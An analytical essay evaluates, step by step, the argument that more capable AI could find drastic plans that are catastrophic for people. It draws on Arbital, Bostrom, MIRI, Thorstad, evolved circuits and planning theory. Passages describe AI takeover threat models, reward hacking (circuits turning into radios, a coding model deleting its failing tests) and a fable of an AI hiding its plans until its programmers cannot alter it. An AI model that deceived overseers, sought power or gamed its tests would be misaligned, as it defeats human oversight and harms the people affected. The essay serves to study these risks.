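# Why more capable AI might find and carry out drastic rearrangements of the world, and whether the argument holds

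## What does the argument claim, and what does it assume?

One argument that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe starts from capability, meaning how well a system achieves set goals across many kinds of task. A more capable system can identify more ways to arrange the physical world and work out how to bring more of them about. Whatever its goal, the best way to achieve it may therefore be among arrangements that no weaker system would have found, and some of those arrangements would not include people. Other arguments for the same conclusion concern people who use AI systems as weapons, or races between states or companies.

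Arbital's *Context disaster*, an entry from the mid-2010s in an online encyclopaedia of AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers intend), illustrates the idea with a fable. Programmers train a system to make people smile. While it is weak, it can only do so by performing its tasks well. Later it controls some simple robots and discovers tickling, which the programmers patch. Later still it reads Wikipedia and learns about heroin, but it doesn't act on this yet because it predicts that the programmers would alter it again. In the end it converts every galaxy it can reach into tiny computers that implement whatever its goal counts as happiness using the fewest resources. Arbital calls the fable extremely oversimplified, but it shows how the system's behaviour can change drastically when its decision procedure stays the same and only its set of options grows.

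### The six steps

1. A more capable system conceives of more arrangements of the world. On a rich problem, according to Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an advanced system will consider possibilities that no person thought of. Noughts and crosses is not rich in this sense, since people can already explore all of it.
2. It finds paths to more of these arrangements. That can mean chaining backwards through unrelated fields, from a wanted result in biology, say, to a purchase order and a piece of code.
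3. It has, or can get, the knowledge, materials and access that the path requires.
4. Its objective ranks one of the new options above the familiar ones.
5. Nothing in its goals or design holds it back. It has no competing concern for people that outweighs the gain, and no limit on its search or its permissions stops the plan.
6. The result is a catastrophe for people.

The first three steps concern what a system can do, and the fourth and fifth concern what it chooses to do. A system could therefore meet the first three and never do anything drastic. The argument also requires all six steps to hold, so it can fail even if each step is likely to hold. If each step had an 80% chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all six holding would be about 26%. At 95% each, it would be about 74%.

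The fourth step assumes that the system has a stable ranking of outcomes, a supposition Arbital makes explicit. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) remarks that it may not be obvious that artificial agents have and optimise goals in this way. The usual defence of the assumption comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades. MIRI's *The Problem* (2025) argues that solving long problems is essentially the same as goal-oriented behaviour, because a system must keep returning to its target as obstacles appear. It offers the chess program Stockfish as a model. Stockfish shows how flexible tactics can serve a rigid goal, but its programmers gave it that goal, so it is weak evidence about systems whose goals emerge from training.

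The argument also assumes that the AI's objective stays roughly the same as its options multiply. If the training that makes the AI more capable also brings its objective closer to what people want, step 4 may fail even as steps 1 to 3 hold.

Finally, the argument assumes that a system's good behavior when it has few options is weak evidence of how it will behave when it has many. The philosopher John Danaher has described the natural objection that engineers could test a system in a constrained setting before release. Arbital replies with an analogy in which random draws from one barrel give statistical guarantees about later draws from that barrel, but not about draws from a second barrel with different contents. This is correct, but as Arbital grants, draws from one barrel can still be good evidence about a similar one. The dispute therefore depends on how closely the stronger system resembles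 the weaker one that was tested.

### Terms

The steps rely on a small vocabulary.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | How well a system achieves set goals across many tasks. It is not a single quantity, and it differs from the power a system holds. | Cutting a model's network connection reduces its power and leaves its capability as it was. |
| Arrangement | A way the physical world could be; formal papers say "outcome". | A new molecule, or a valley under a reservoir. |
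| Option set | The plans a system can both think of and evaluate at a given time. | A chess beginner's holds the obvious captures; a master's also holds sacrifices. |
| Reachable | Said of an arrangement that some plan open to the system would bring about with useful probability, given its knowledge, materials and access. | For a castaway, a raft is reachable and a car is not. |
| Objective | Whatever ranks outcomes for the system when it chooses a plan. | For a chess program, winning above drawing above losing. |
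| Proxy objective | An objective that stands in for what people want and matches it only in part. | Counting smiles in place of happiness. |
| Optimisation power | How small a share of all possible outcomes is at least as good, by the system's own ranking, as the one it achieved; the unit is the bit. | An outcome in the best millionth: about 20 bits. |
| Drastic action | An action with large, hard-to-reverse effects well outside what the people who set the task intended. | Taking over a city's power supply to finish a calculation. |
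| Reward hacking | Scoring well on a proxy objective in a way that defeats its purpose. | A coding model deletes the tests that its program fails. |
| Time horizon | The length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. | With a 50% horizon of two hours, a model completes half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours. |
| Catastrophe | Human extinction or a comparable permanent loss; some formal papers have their own definition. | The death of everyone, but not a regional blackout. |

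### Where the argument comes from

The picture of search behind the first two steps owes much to Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Yudkowsky (2008), in the blog post *Optimization*, took a Toyota Corolla, which contains something like 10²⁹ atoms. Almost none of the ways to arrange those atoms make a vehicle of any kind, so whoever designed the car hit a minute target in an enormous space. Planning has the same structure, he argued: legal chess moves far outnumber winning ones. He proposed to measure the feat by counting every outcome that the optimiser ranks at least as high as the one it achieved, and comparing that with the total:

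optimisation power in bits = log₂ (all possible outcomes ÷ outcomes at least as good as the one achieved)

If a thousand outcomes in a million are at least as good as the one achieved, the optimiser has exerted about 10 bits; if only one is, it has exerted about 20. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody can calculate this exactly outside small, formal domains. The measure also ignores the resources used, so a blind exhaustive search would score very well, and he suggested dividing by those resources to correct for this. A high figure doesn't imply harm, since even an ordinary family car is an extremely improbable arrangement of matter.

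In a reply to a reader under the same post, Yudkowsky came closer to the later argument. He wrote that people who drill for geothermal energy to light their homes pursue the same goal as candle-makers did, but through parts of physics that the candle-makers did not suspect. A less knowledgeable planner could not have listed geothermal energy among the ways to reach that goal.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, finds the full case for existential risk implicit in another text that Yudkowsky published in 2008. The philosopher Nick Bostrom then stated its two main premises in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first is that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals, and the second is that many goals share certain intermediate aims, which he listed. He credited two 2008 papers by Stephen Omohundro as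 the pioneering work on the second premise. His book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the argument at length and gave the name "perverse instantiation" to cases where a system satisfies the letter of its goal in a way its designers never intended.

The Arbital pages added the growing set of options as a separate cause of failure, which they called "more possibilities, more problems". They expressed it as a semi-formal inequality in which the best policy from a narrow set is good for people and the best from a wider set is bad. They distinguished this from the treacherous turn, in which a system already has other preferences and hides them until nobody can stop it. Testing could, in principle, detect those hidden preferences early, but when the trouble comes purely from new options, the weak system may be behaving well without hiding anything.

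Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, presented the argument to general readers in September 2025 with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mainly made its conclusion stronger, claiming that if any group builds superintelligence (a system better than any human at almost every mental task) with methods like today's, everyone will die. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) describes loss of control as the book's "default outcome".

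### Two borrowed ideas

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. A system could have a great deal of it and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or computing digits of pi. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) contrasts this with the hope of Derek Parfit and Peter Singer that moral insight might come with the capacity to reason. Bostrom answers that even if moral facts exist and motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a system might plan superbly and still be unable to grasp them. Häggström discusses a different objection, from Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon, that the standard argument uses "intelligence" in a general sense for the claim that AI would escape human control and in an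 instrumental sense for the claim that any goal is possible. The objection fails if skill at planning alone is enough to escape control, which is a question about steps 2 and 3.

*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) distinguishes a strong version of the orthogonality thesis from a weak one. In the strong version, nearly every pairing of intelligence and goal is compatible in any given environment. In the weak version, for nearly every pairing, some environment exists in which the two are compatible. Neither version predicts which goals developers will produce. The thesis therefore answers the objection that a sufficiently intelligent system would be too wise to do harm, but step 4 still has to be shown.

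Instrumental convergence is the idea that many different final goals give reason to pursue the same intermediate ones. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better cognition, better technology and more resources. Even a modest goal can lead a system to keep seeking resources. A system told to make 32 paperclips could go on acquiring them to check repeatedly that it had made exactly 32. Bostrom's example holds only if the extra checking has no relevant downside and no other action has a higher expected value. He adds that agents may not find expansion worthwhile if they have no easy way to acquire resources or have rivals of similar power. Capability matters because better technology makes resources easier to acquire, so even a slight benefit becomes worth pursuing.

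Thorstad objects that this reasoning conflates three claims of very different strength: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that they would pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He would find money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Catastrophe requires the third claim, and he argues that neither the informal arguments nor the best-known power-seeking theorems establish it.

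### Possible, more likely, or the default

A similar slide affects the link between capability and drastic action, where people often run three claims together.

The weakest version is that capability makes drastic action possible. It needs steps 1 to 3 and some objective, perhaps a human one, that the action would serve. In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) argues that the fundamental danger is the raw power that superintelligence would confer, whether or not a system ever goes rogue. Bostrom's 2012 conclusion was also guarded. He wrote that people "cannot blithely assume" that a superintelligence set to compute pi would leave human interests alone.

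A stronger claim is that capability makes drastic action more likely. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, review an argument of this kind, that advanced systems are likely to seek power dangerously "under certain assumptions". Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, makes a related argument that also covers the incentives to build such systems. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, and later at more than 10%. These estimates of the level of risk do not establish that risk rises with capability when everything else stays fixed. Risk could fall over some range of capability if more capable systems also understand better what people mean.

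The strongest claim is that drastic action, and catastrophe with it, will happen by default unless someone takes special measures. *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes of training powerful AI* bases this claim on the demands of novel scientific work and the imprecision of training on behaviour. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of extinction at more than 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. Part of MIRI's case is a counting argument that most of the world states a superintelligence might try to produce are incompatible with human life.

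Counting alone cannot establish that conclusion, for a reason Yudkowsky himself gave in 2008. Shaking a box of atoms will almost never produce a rabbit, yet rabbits exist because natural selection does not draw at random. Training does not draw goals at random either, so the default claim needs a premise about what training tends to produce. MIRI's premise is that training instils unpredictable stand-ins for its target, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat that served them well until they invented junk food. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer as systems meet a wider range of situations. He reports asking GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he describes as far from the best, whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer as fast as possible. It refused and gave moral reasons. MIRI's answer is that a system can pass an ethics test without having human values.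 MIRI's position is stronger on this example, because GPT-4o had no means of giving anyone a tumour, so its reply is better evidence of what it could say about the plan than of how it would rank the plan if the option were real.

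## Does greater capability let a system conceive of more arrangements of matter?

Step 1 of the argument is that a more capable system conceives of more arrangements of the world. When the purpose is to choose a plan, conceiving of an arrangement takes three abilities. A system must generate the arrangement as a candidate, judge how well it would serve the objective, and know the rules that make it work, since it can't judge correctly without them. A machine can be excellent at one of these and very poor at another, whereas a human engineer tends to gain all three together over a career.

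A program that prints random molecular structures will eventually print every small molecule, including medicines that nobody has made yet. But it hasn't conceived of a medicine in any useful sense, because it can't tell the medicines from the useless structures. The option set therefore includes only plans that a system can both generate and evaluate. If a program generates a million candidates but has time to evaluate only a thousand, it has at most a thousand options.

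Even when people have the right arrangement of matter in front of them, they can mispredict what it will do because they don't fully know the rules that govern it. In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) gives the example of Castle Bravo, the thermonuclear bomb that the United States tested on Bikini Atoll in 1954. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons, but it yielded 15. They had believed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb, lithium-6, would contribute, but the lithium-7 turned into tritium far faster than they expected. Nielsen argues that outstanding scientists can miss deadly possibilities latent in nature. A system would have needed better nuclear physics to foresee the larger yield, since a faster computer using the same physics would only have made the same mistake sooner.

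### Measuring how far a search gets

Yudkowsky measures a search's optimisation power as −log₂ p bits, where p is the share of all possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one the search reached. *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, a 2023 blog post, gives the example of an agent that achieves the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so p is 1/4 and the agent has exerted 2 bits of optimisation power.

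Every further bit halves the share, which limits blind search. Suppose a system draws N candidates at random and keeps the best. On average, that candidate is near the top 1/N of the space, so the system gains roughly log₂ N bits, or about 10 from a thousand draws and 20 from a million. Doubling the machine's speed adds only one bit. Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) observes that producing a play as good as Shakespeare's by randomly reordering a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries, so the plays did not come from blind sampling. To gain much more than log₂ N bits, a system must use some structure in the problem, for example by improving on partial successes or reasoning from known rules.

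The measure has a serious weakness: the score depends on how someone counts the outcomes. If eight outcomes that nobody wants are added to the eight above, the same result becomes the second best of sixteen and scores 3 bits, although the agent has done nothing more. Arrangements of matter have no natural list. A garden shed scores an enormous number of bits if every position of every atom counts as a separate outcome, but very few if only the kinds of building in a catalogue count.

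*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to fix this by replacing the count with a default probability, the chance of a result at least this good if the agent did nothing or took some standard action. A score of two bits then means that the default chance was one in four. A commenter under the post objected that finding the right default is nearly the whole problem. A taco is easy to get in Berkeley and hard to get in a desert, and the measure reflects this only if somebody builds it into the distribution. The measure also uses only the order of the outcomes, so the second best of three gets the same score whether it is almost as good as the best or barely better than the worst. The post tries a version that accounts for how much better one outcome is than another, but adding a terrible outcome with no chance of happening can make that score as low as anyone likes.

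The definition also leaves out effort. The same commenter imagined two buttons, one that produces the best possible world by the agent's own ranking and one that produces a taco. Pressing either takes the same effort, yet the scores are vastly different. Yudkowsky answered a similar complaint in 2008 by saying that he was not trying to describe how hard a space is to search, since a problem that stumps one kind of searcher may be trivial for another. That is a fair defence of the definition, but it means that a high score cannot show that a system thought of more possibilities than its rivals, because the system may have had an easier way to reach a highly ranked outcome.

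### Cognitive uncontainability

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* instead considers what an observer could foresee, starting with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves. A weaker player therefore can't predict its exact moves, but may confidently predict that it will win. Arbital calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when people can't survey in advance the strategies it might use.

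In the strong form, the agent's strategy relies on facts that people don't have, so they would not recognise it as a good one even if they saw it. Arbital gives the example of someone in the 11th century trying to cool a house. They would understand why running cold river water over nearby surfaces might work, but they would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution unless someone ran the machine or explained it, because they would not know the facts about gases and heat that it depends on.

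The analogy applies to people today more in some domains than in others. A domain is rich, relative to some level of intelligence, when its possibilities are too many and too irregular for that intelligence to find all the best strategies, and when its known rules don't firmly limit what someone could achieve in it. Chemistry has some firm limits. No chemist, however clever, can turn lead into gold with a chemical reaction, because chemical reactions don't change atomic nuclei. Human psychology and cell biology have far fewer such limits. The 11th-century observer knew almost no physics, whereas modern physicists understand everyday matter very well, so the air conditioner example is better evidence for surprises in biology or engineering than for surprises in the basic laws of physics.

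Noughts and crosses is not a rich domain, and even a perfect player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategies. But Arbital adds that the computer playing the game is itself a physical object in a complicated world. If the program could make its transistors act as a radio and reach the internet, its options would include actions outside the game. In Arbital's example, it pays a bystander to punch its opponent. An experiment described below shows that the radio is less fanciful than it sounds, but a program that merely plays the game has no such route unless something in its design or training leads it to look for one.

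Arbital concedes that a system less competent than people overall can still surprise them by searching a part of the space that they find hard to search. It says most anecdotes about algorithms doing surprising things fit this description. Surprise alone is therefore poor evidence of capability, and each well-known machine-found design raises the question of how the machine found it.

### Machine-found designs

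Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a physical field-programmable gate array, a chip with a grid of logic cells whose functions and connections software can reset. Thompson used a corner of 100 cells and described each possible configuration with a string of 1,800 bits. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one by holding its output at 5 volts for one and at zero for the other. An engineer would use a clock or an external timing component, but Thompson allowed neither. Each cell responds within a few nanoseconds, about five orders of magnitude less than the periods the circuit had to distinguish, and many people thought the task was impossible.

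The algorithm began with 50 random strings. It loaded each one onto the chip, fed it ten half-second bursts of tone and scored how much the output voltage differed between the two frequencies. The best string passed unchanged into the next generation. The algorithm bred the other 49 mainly from the high scorers, with a few random mutations in each. No circuit in the first generation could do the task, and the top scorer put out a constant 5 volts. By generation 3,500 the output looked perfect on an oscilloscope apart from rare spikes, and those had gone by about generation 4,100. Thompson ran 5,000 generations over two to three weeks, or about 250,000 trials. Blind sampling would have gained about 18 bits from that many trials.

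The final circuit needed only 32 cells. Several of them had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit performed worse when Thompson fixed their values. He thought they probably affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling. Human designers deliberately exclude such effects by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts can interact. Otherwise, they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon at once. The algorithm needed no equations because it tested each candidate circuit on the chip itself.

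Thompson's account also shows how much the search depends on the scoring method. Earlier experiments failed when the score recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logic levels. Small improvements did not raise that score, so the search could not build on them. The finished design also had limits. It worked perfectly over the range of about 10 °C that it was exposed to during evolution. When Thompson moved the fittest circuit to another part of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%, though another member of the final population did almost perfectly there.

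*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) reports an odder result from the same kind of experiment. Layzell wanted a 25 kHz oscillator without capacitors, so he gave an evolutionary algorithm ten transistors on a board of programmable switches. Randomly connected transistors hardly ever oscillate, so he also rewarded any strong output signal, even noise, to get the process started. Of 20 runs, 10 produced oscillators within 1% of the target frequency. Some other circuits scored highly without oscillating stably, an early example of reward hacking. They had become radio receivers, using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial and amplifying signals from nearby computers. Those signals were steady enough over the 2-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score.

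Nobody had specified radio reception as an option. Bird and Layzell argue that a simulation could hardly have produced it, because programmers must decide in advance which features of the surroundings can affect a circuit, and include only those they think relevant. Some of the successful oscillators also depended on their surroundings, and stopped when someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby bench.

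These circuits fit the definition of strong uncontainability awkwardly. An engineer who applied the ordinary rules of digital logic to Thompson's diagram would have expected the circuit to fail, much as the 11th-century observer would have expected the air conditioner to fail. But the algorithm had no knowledge of physics and found the circuits through trials on the physical chip. A very simple system can therefore arrive at arrangements that experts would not recognise in advance, provided that it can run many trials in the real world. For such systems, access to experiments explains much of what the argument attributes to capability.

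Physicists have searched for new gravitational-wave detector designs without doing physical experiments. These detectors measure tiny distortions of space caused by events such as colliding black holes. Krenn, Drori and Adhikari (2023), in *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors*, calculated that ten optical elements can form more than 100 million distinct layouts, each with its own continuous settings, such as the reflectivity of its mirrors. Nobody could search the layouts one by one, so the physicists wrote down one large grid of mirrors, beamsplitters and lasers that turns into different layouts as its settings change. The smallest version has up to 187 adjustable settings and can reproduce human designs as special cases.

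Their program, Urania, ran 1,000 local optimisations in parallel. Each one took a design from a shared pool, favouring the better ones, and adjusted its settings to improve the simulated sensitivity. Improved designs replaced the ones they came from, and a separate routine removed parts that made no difference. After about 1.5 million hours of processor time, Urania had found 50 designs that beat the best human layout in simulation. Krenn and colleagues had also optimised the settings of that layout, the planned LIGO Voyager detector, so better tuning alone could not explain the improvement. At the frequencies where merged neutron stars should emit their signal, the best design was on average 4.1 times as sensitive as the optimised baseline, which could let it detect nearly 69 times as many events.

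Urania would make almost no progress for long periods and then improve suddenly when it reached a new strategy. If that pattern is common, a search that has found nothing unusual so far is weak evidence about what a longer search would find.

Physicists could work out afterwards why several of the designs succeed. Many of them pump light into the detector's arms from the sides with two weak lasers, instead of using one strong laser and a central beamsplitter as the usual layout does. The Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events in the universe*, which announced the work's publication in *Physical Review X* in 2025, quotes Krenn as saying that humans now have the task of understanding what the machine has done. Even so, these designs do not meet the strong definition. Physicists already knew every rule in the simulator and could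 have tested any sketch by running the same software, but they had not come up with these designs. Klimesch's abstract in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* describes such methods as having different biases from human experts, which is close to Arbital's point about searching elsewhere.

Fast search produced the circuit, the radio and the detectors without general intelligence. In each case people chose the building blocks and decided how designs were scored. More search produced arrangements that people had missed, so step 1 holds in this limited sense. But the detectors exist only in simulation, where an error in the model would carry over into every design. Krenn and colleagues note that when they scored designs at too few frequencies, the search often returned pathological solutions.

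### Proofs and an enzyme from general-purpose models

The systems in those experiments could not choose a problem or switch to another. A better test of step 1 would give general-purpose models of different capability the same problems and resources. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, built such a test for mathematics. Its *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 problems from the large collection left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026.

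*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests models on 68 open problems, which Bloom chose from 652 for their interest and difficulty. A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The axioms fix the rules and the checking is automatic, so the model's main task is to come up with an argument that works. It gets one attempt at each problem, limited to $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model and one of the five tested, solved two problems (3%).

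This is a high standard, since no mathematician had solved any of the problems when Bloom chose them. But a score so close to zero leaves little room to rank five models, so the run is weak evidence about how the supply of ideas grows with capability. It is also a poor guide to the limit of what AI can solve. According to Epoch AI, the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released in October 2026 solved many of the 68 problems. Those solutions fall outside the benchmark's fixed budget, so the increase over 3% could come from a better model, more computing or both. Proofs are also not arrangements of matter, and they are much easier to check than a new material or drug because a computer can check them without an experiment.

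A recent claim from biology is closer to physical design. On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI model Claude had found a previously unknown enzyme system, which the company named ART, in viruses that infect bacteria. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* reports that about 950 Claude agents spent 21 hours searching a database of DNA sequences. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA, and picked 20 for closer study. One agent noticed a string of short repeats beside one of these genes and a gene for an unknown protein. The layout resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

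People gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory work. They told the agents to look for "interesting new examples" of the enzyme, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Unlike the detector search, this one had no formula for what counted as "interesting", so the agents had to use broad biological knowledge to judge which patterns deserved attention. But nobody yet knows what ART does, and no peer-reviewed journal has published the work.

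Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, then said that he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years without publishing their work. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he says that they had regularly used Claude for three years and shared key findings with it. He worries that Anthropic used this information to train later models. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team has no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication on ART. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* finds no established evidence that Anthropic used Mestre's work. It adds that Anthropic acknowledged that earlier research had identified the enzyme. Anthropic's claim is about the pattern of repeats beside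 the enzyme.

If Anthropic is right about the training data, Claude reached in hours a finding that specialists had also reached, which would be good evidence of speed and competent judgement. If Mestre's suspicion is right, the search was partly a matter of recall. Either way, the finding was not beyond the reach of human experts, since a human team says it got there first. ART also already exists in nature, and recognising it is a different achievement from conceiving of an arrangement that has never existed, although people later build tools from knowledge of such systems.

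### Does more computing mean more intelligence?

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) doubt that search of this kind amounts to intelligence. They use the standard model of choice under uncertainty, in which a decision maker has a choice set C of possible actions, a set S of possible states of nature, and a function w(c, s) that gives the value of action c in state s. Decision theory takes all three as given. Dominitz and Manski locate intelligence in specifying S, which requires a realistic view of how the world might be, rather than in computing the best action afterwards, since a calculator computes faster than a person and nobody thinks it more intelligent.

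Their framework explains the air conditioner. Suppose a householder who wants to cool her home can either dig a channel for river water or build a box with a compressor and coils. The channel is worth 3 to her whatever the physics. The box is worth −1 if expanding a gas does not cool it and 10 if it does. If her S contains only the state in which expansion does not cool the gas, the channel is better in every state she allows for, so the box is "dominated" and she can discard it. Once she adds the other state, the box is no longer dominated. She will still dig the channel if she guards against the worst case, but if she maximises expected value, she will build the box once she thinks the chance that it works is above 4/11, or about 36%.

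A decision maker who considers too few possible states of the world will reject good options, and one who considers too many will keep bad ones. Better knowledge can shorten a list of plans as well as lengthen it. Chemists, for example, have fewer schemes for making gold than alchemists did. But the number of workable plans that a system recognises as workable should grow with knowledge.

Dominitz and Manski treat the range of actions separately. Research in marketing and behavioural economics suggests that people often choose from a consideration set, meaning the available options they actually think about. Some researchers believe that people narrow their options on purpose because evaluating all of them would take too much effort. Dominitz and Manski regard this as a lack of intelligence only if the person could have recognised and evaluated every option without effort.

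For step 1, it matters little whether considering more options counts as intelligence, because the argument needs only the options. A system with more computing power can evaluate more of them, as Urania did with its 1.5 million processor hours. But Dominitz and Manski are right that computing alone cannot establish which assumptions about the world are true. They see no sign that today's dominant approach to machine learning will outperform people at choosing credible assumptions where data are missing. A search based on false assumptions will reject workable plans and select unworkable ones, however long it runs.

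A philosophical objection is that "more capable" has no single correct measure. In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no neutral way to list or weight them. Someone could still combine test results into a single score, but another equally plausible formula would give a very different one. Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", which mixes superhuman abilities with errors few people would make, sometimes within the same domain.

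Chilson and Schwitzgebel give the example of image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. Researchers can make these programs mislabel a picture by altering it in ways that no person would notice. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite later experiments in which the programs turned out to respond consistently to real features of the images that people cannot see, though many critics had taken the mislabeling as proof that such programs understand nothing. An image classifier may therefore detect features that no person would, even if it misses some that are obvious to people.

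If Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right, step 1 cannot assume a single scale of intelligence on which a more capable system can do everything a less capable one can, and more. A new model might be better at proposing molecules but no better at predicting which of them are toxic. As they accept, a single scale leaves out a lot only to the extent that different abilities don't improve together. A narrower version of step 1 survives the objection. Within a given domain, a system that gets better at generating candidates, judging them or knowing the rules, and no worse at the other two, will usually have more workable options.

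The objection does not make surprises less likely. Two systems with different strengths can think of partly different options, so a machine with many human weaknesses may easily think of some that no person has. Nielsen points out that the number of possible designs grows so fast that almost all possible technologies will never be invented, however long anyone explores. Even a very capable system would find only a small fraction of them, and which ones it found would depend on how it searched.

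## Can a system find a workable path to an arrangement it has conceived?

A chess player can picture checkmate in any position, even when there is no way to force it. Step 2 of the argument is that a more capable system finds workable paths to more of the arrangements it conceives. Computer scientists call the search for such paths planning and have worked on it since about 1966, when researchers wanted a wheeled robot to act on its own.

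*Introduction to AI Planning* (Aiello and Georgievski, 2024) describes a planning problem as a set of possible states, a starting state, one or more goal states, and a set of actions that each turn one state into another. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state. In the paper's example, a person is inside a locked house, doesn't have the keys, and wants to be outside with them. The door opens only with the keys, so the plan is to get the keys, open the door and leave. The example involves three facts that can each be true or false, so there are 2³ = 8 possible states.

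Each additional fact doubles the number of states, so 30 facts give about a billion. With b choices at each of d steps, there are b^d possible sequences. Ten choices at each of 20 steps make 10²⁰ sequences, and a computer that tried a billion per second would need more than 3,000 years to try them all. Practical problems often involve far more than ten choices. Aiello and Georgievski calculate that a freight company with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations has 45 million possible loading actions.

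Planners avoid most of this work. Many sequences lead to the same state, which a planner needs to examine only once. It can also work backwards from the goal or divide the problem. If the 20 steps split into four independent subgoals of five steps each, the planner has four sets of 10⁵ sequences to search, or 400,000 in all. Choosing good subgoals takes knowledge of the domain. Making the computer ten times as fast only lets a blind search with ten choices per step look one step further ahead in the same time.

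### What the complexity theorems rule out

Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, proved that planning in the STRIPS format is PSPACE-complete in general. This format, which comes from an early robot planner, describes each state by a list of facts and each action by the facts it requires and changes. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the problem's description. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as any other in the class. Nobody knows a fast method that solves every case of such a problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

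Planning is difficult partly because a problem with a short description can require an enormously long plan. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving a stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 64 discs take about 18 billion billion moves. The memory needed stays small because a planner can pick a halfway state, check whether it can get there, and reuse the same memory to check the second half, splitting each half in the same way. According to *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS₁¹* (2026), the problem stays PSPACE-complete even if each action changes only one fact, as long as actions can have any number of preconditions.

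Nobody could carry out a plan with billions of billions of steps, so step 2 concerns plans of manageable length. Finding such a plan is a problem in NP, the class of problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. NP includes problems that nobody can solve efficiently in general, but a planner that guesses a good plan can at least confirm that it works.

A worst-case theorem also concerns only the hardest problems in a class, so it doesn't show whether a particular problem, such as setting up a factory, is hard. *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) observes that planning programs work well in many domains despite Bylander's theorem, and reports Bylander's explanation that they exploit features of each domain. *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) examines the test problems from a series of planning competitions. In the third competition,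 deciding whether a plan existed within a given length was NP-complete in every domain, but deciding whether any plan existed was easy in every domain except the card game Freecell. For 20 domains across the competitions, the efficient methods were trivial and mostly tackled one subgoal at a time.

A drastic plan can work without being the shortest, so the difficulty of finding the shortest plan gives people little protection. But the competitions also make planning easier than it would be in the real world, because their designers supply a complete list of facts and actions. Classical planning assumes that each action has one predictable effect and that nothing else changes the world. A system that planned to rebuild a valley would have to discover the relevant facts itself while people went on changing them.

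A newer theorem concerns accuracy instead of computing time. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that, under strict definitions, no system can be accurate, trusted and capable of human-level reasoning at once. The theorem covers planning. An accurate system never gives a wrong answer, although it may decline to answer. People trust a system if they assume it is accurate. A system reasons at human level only if it has some chance of solving each problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

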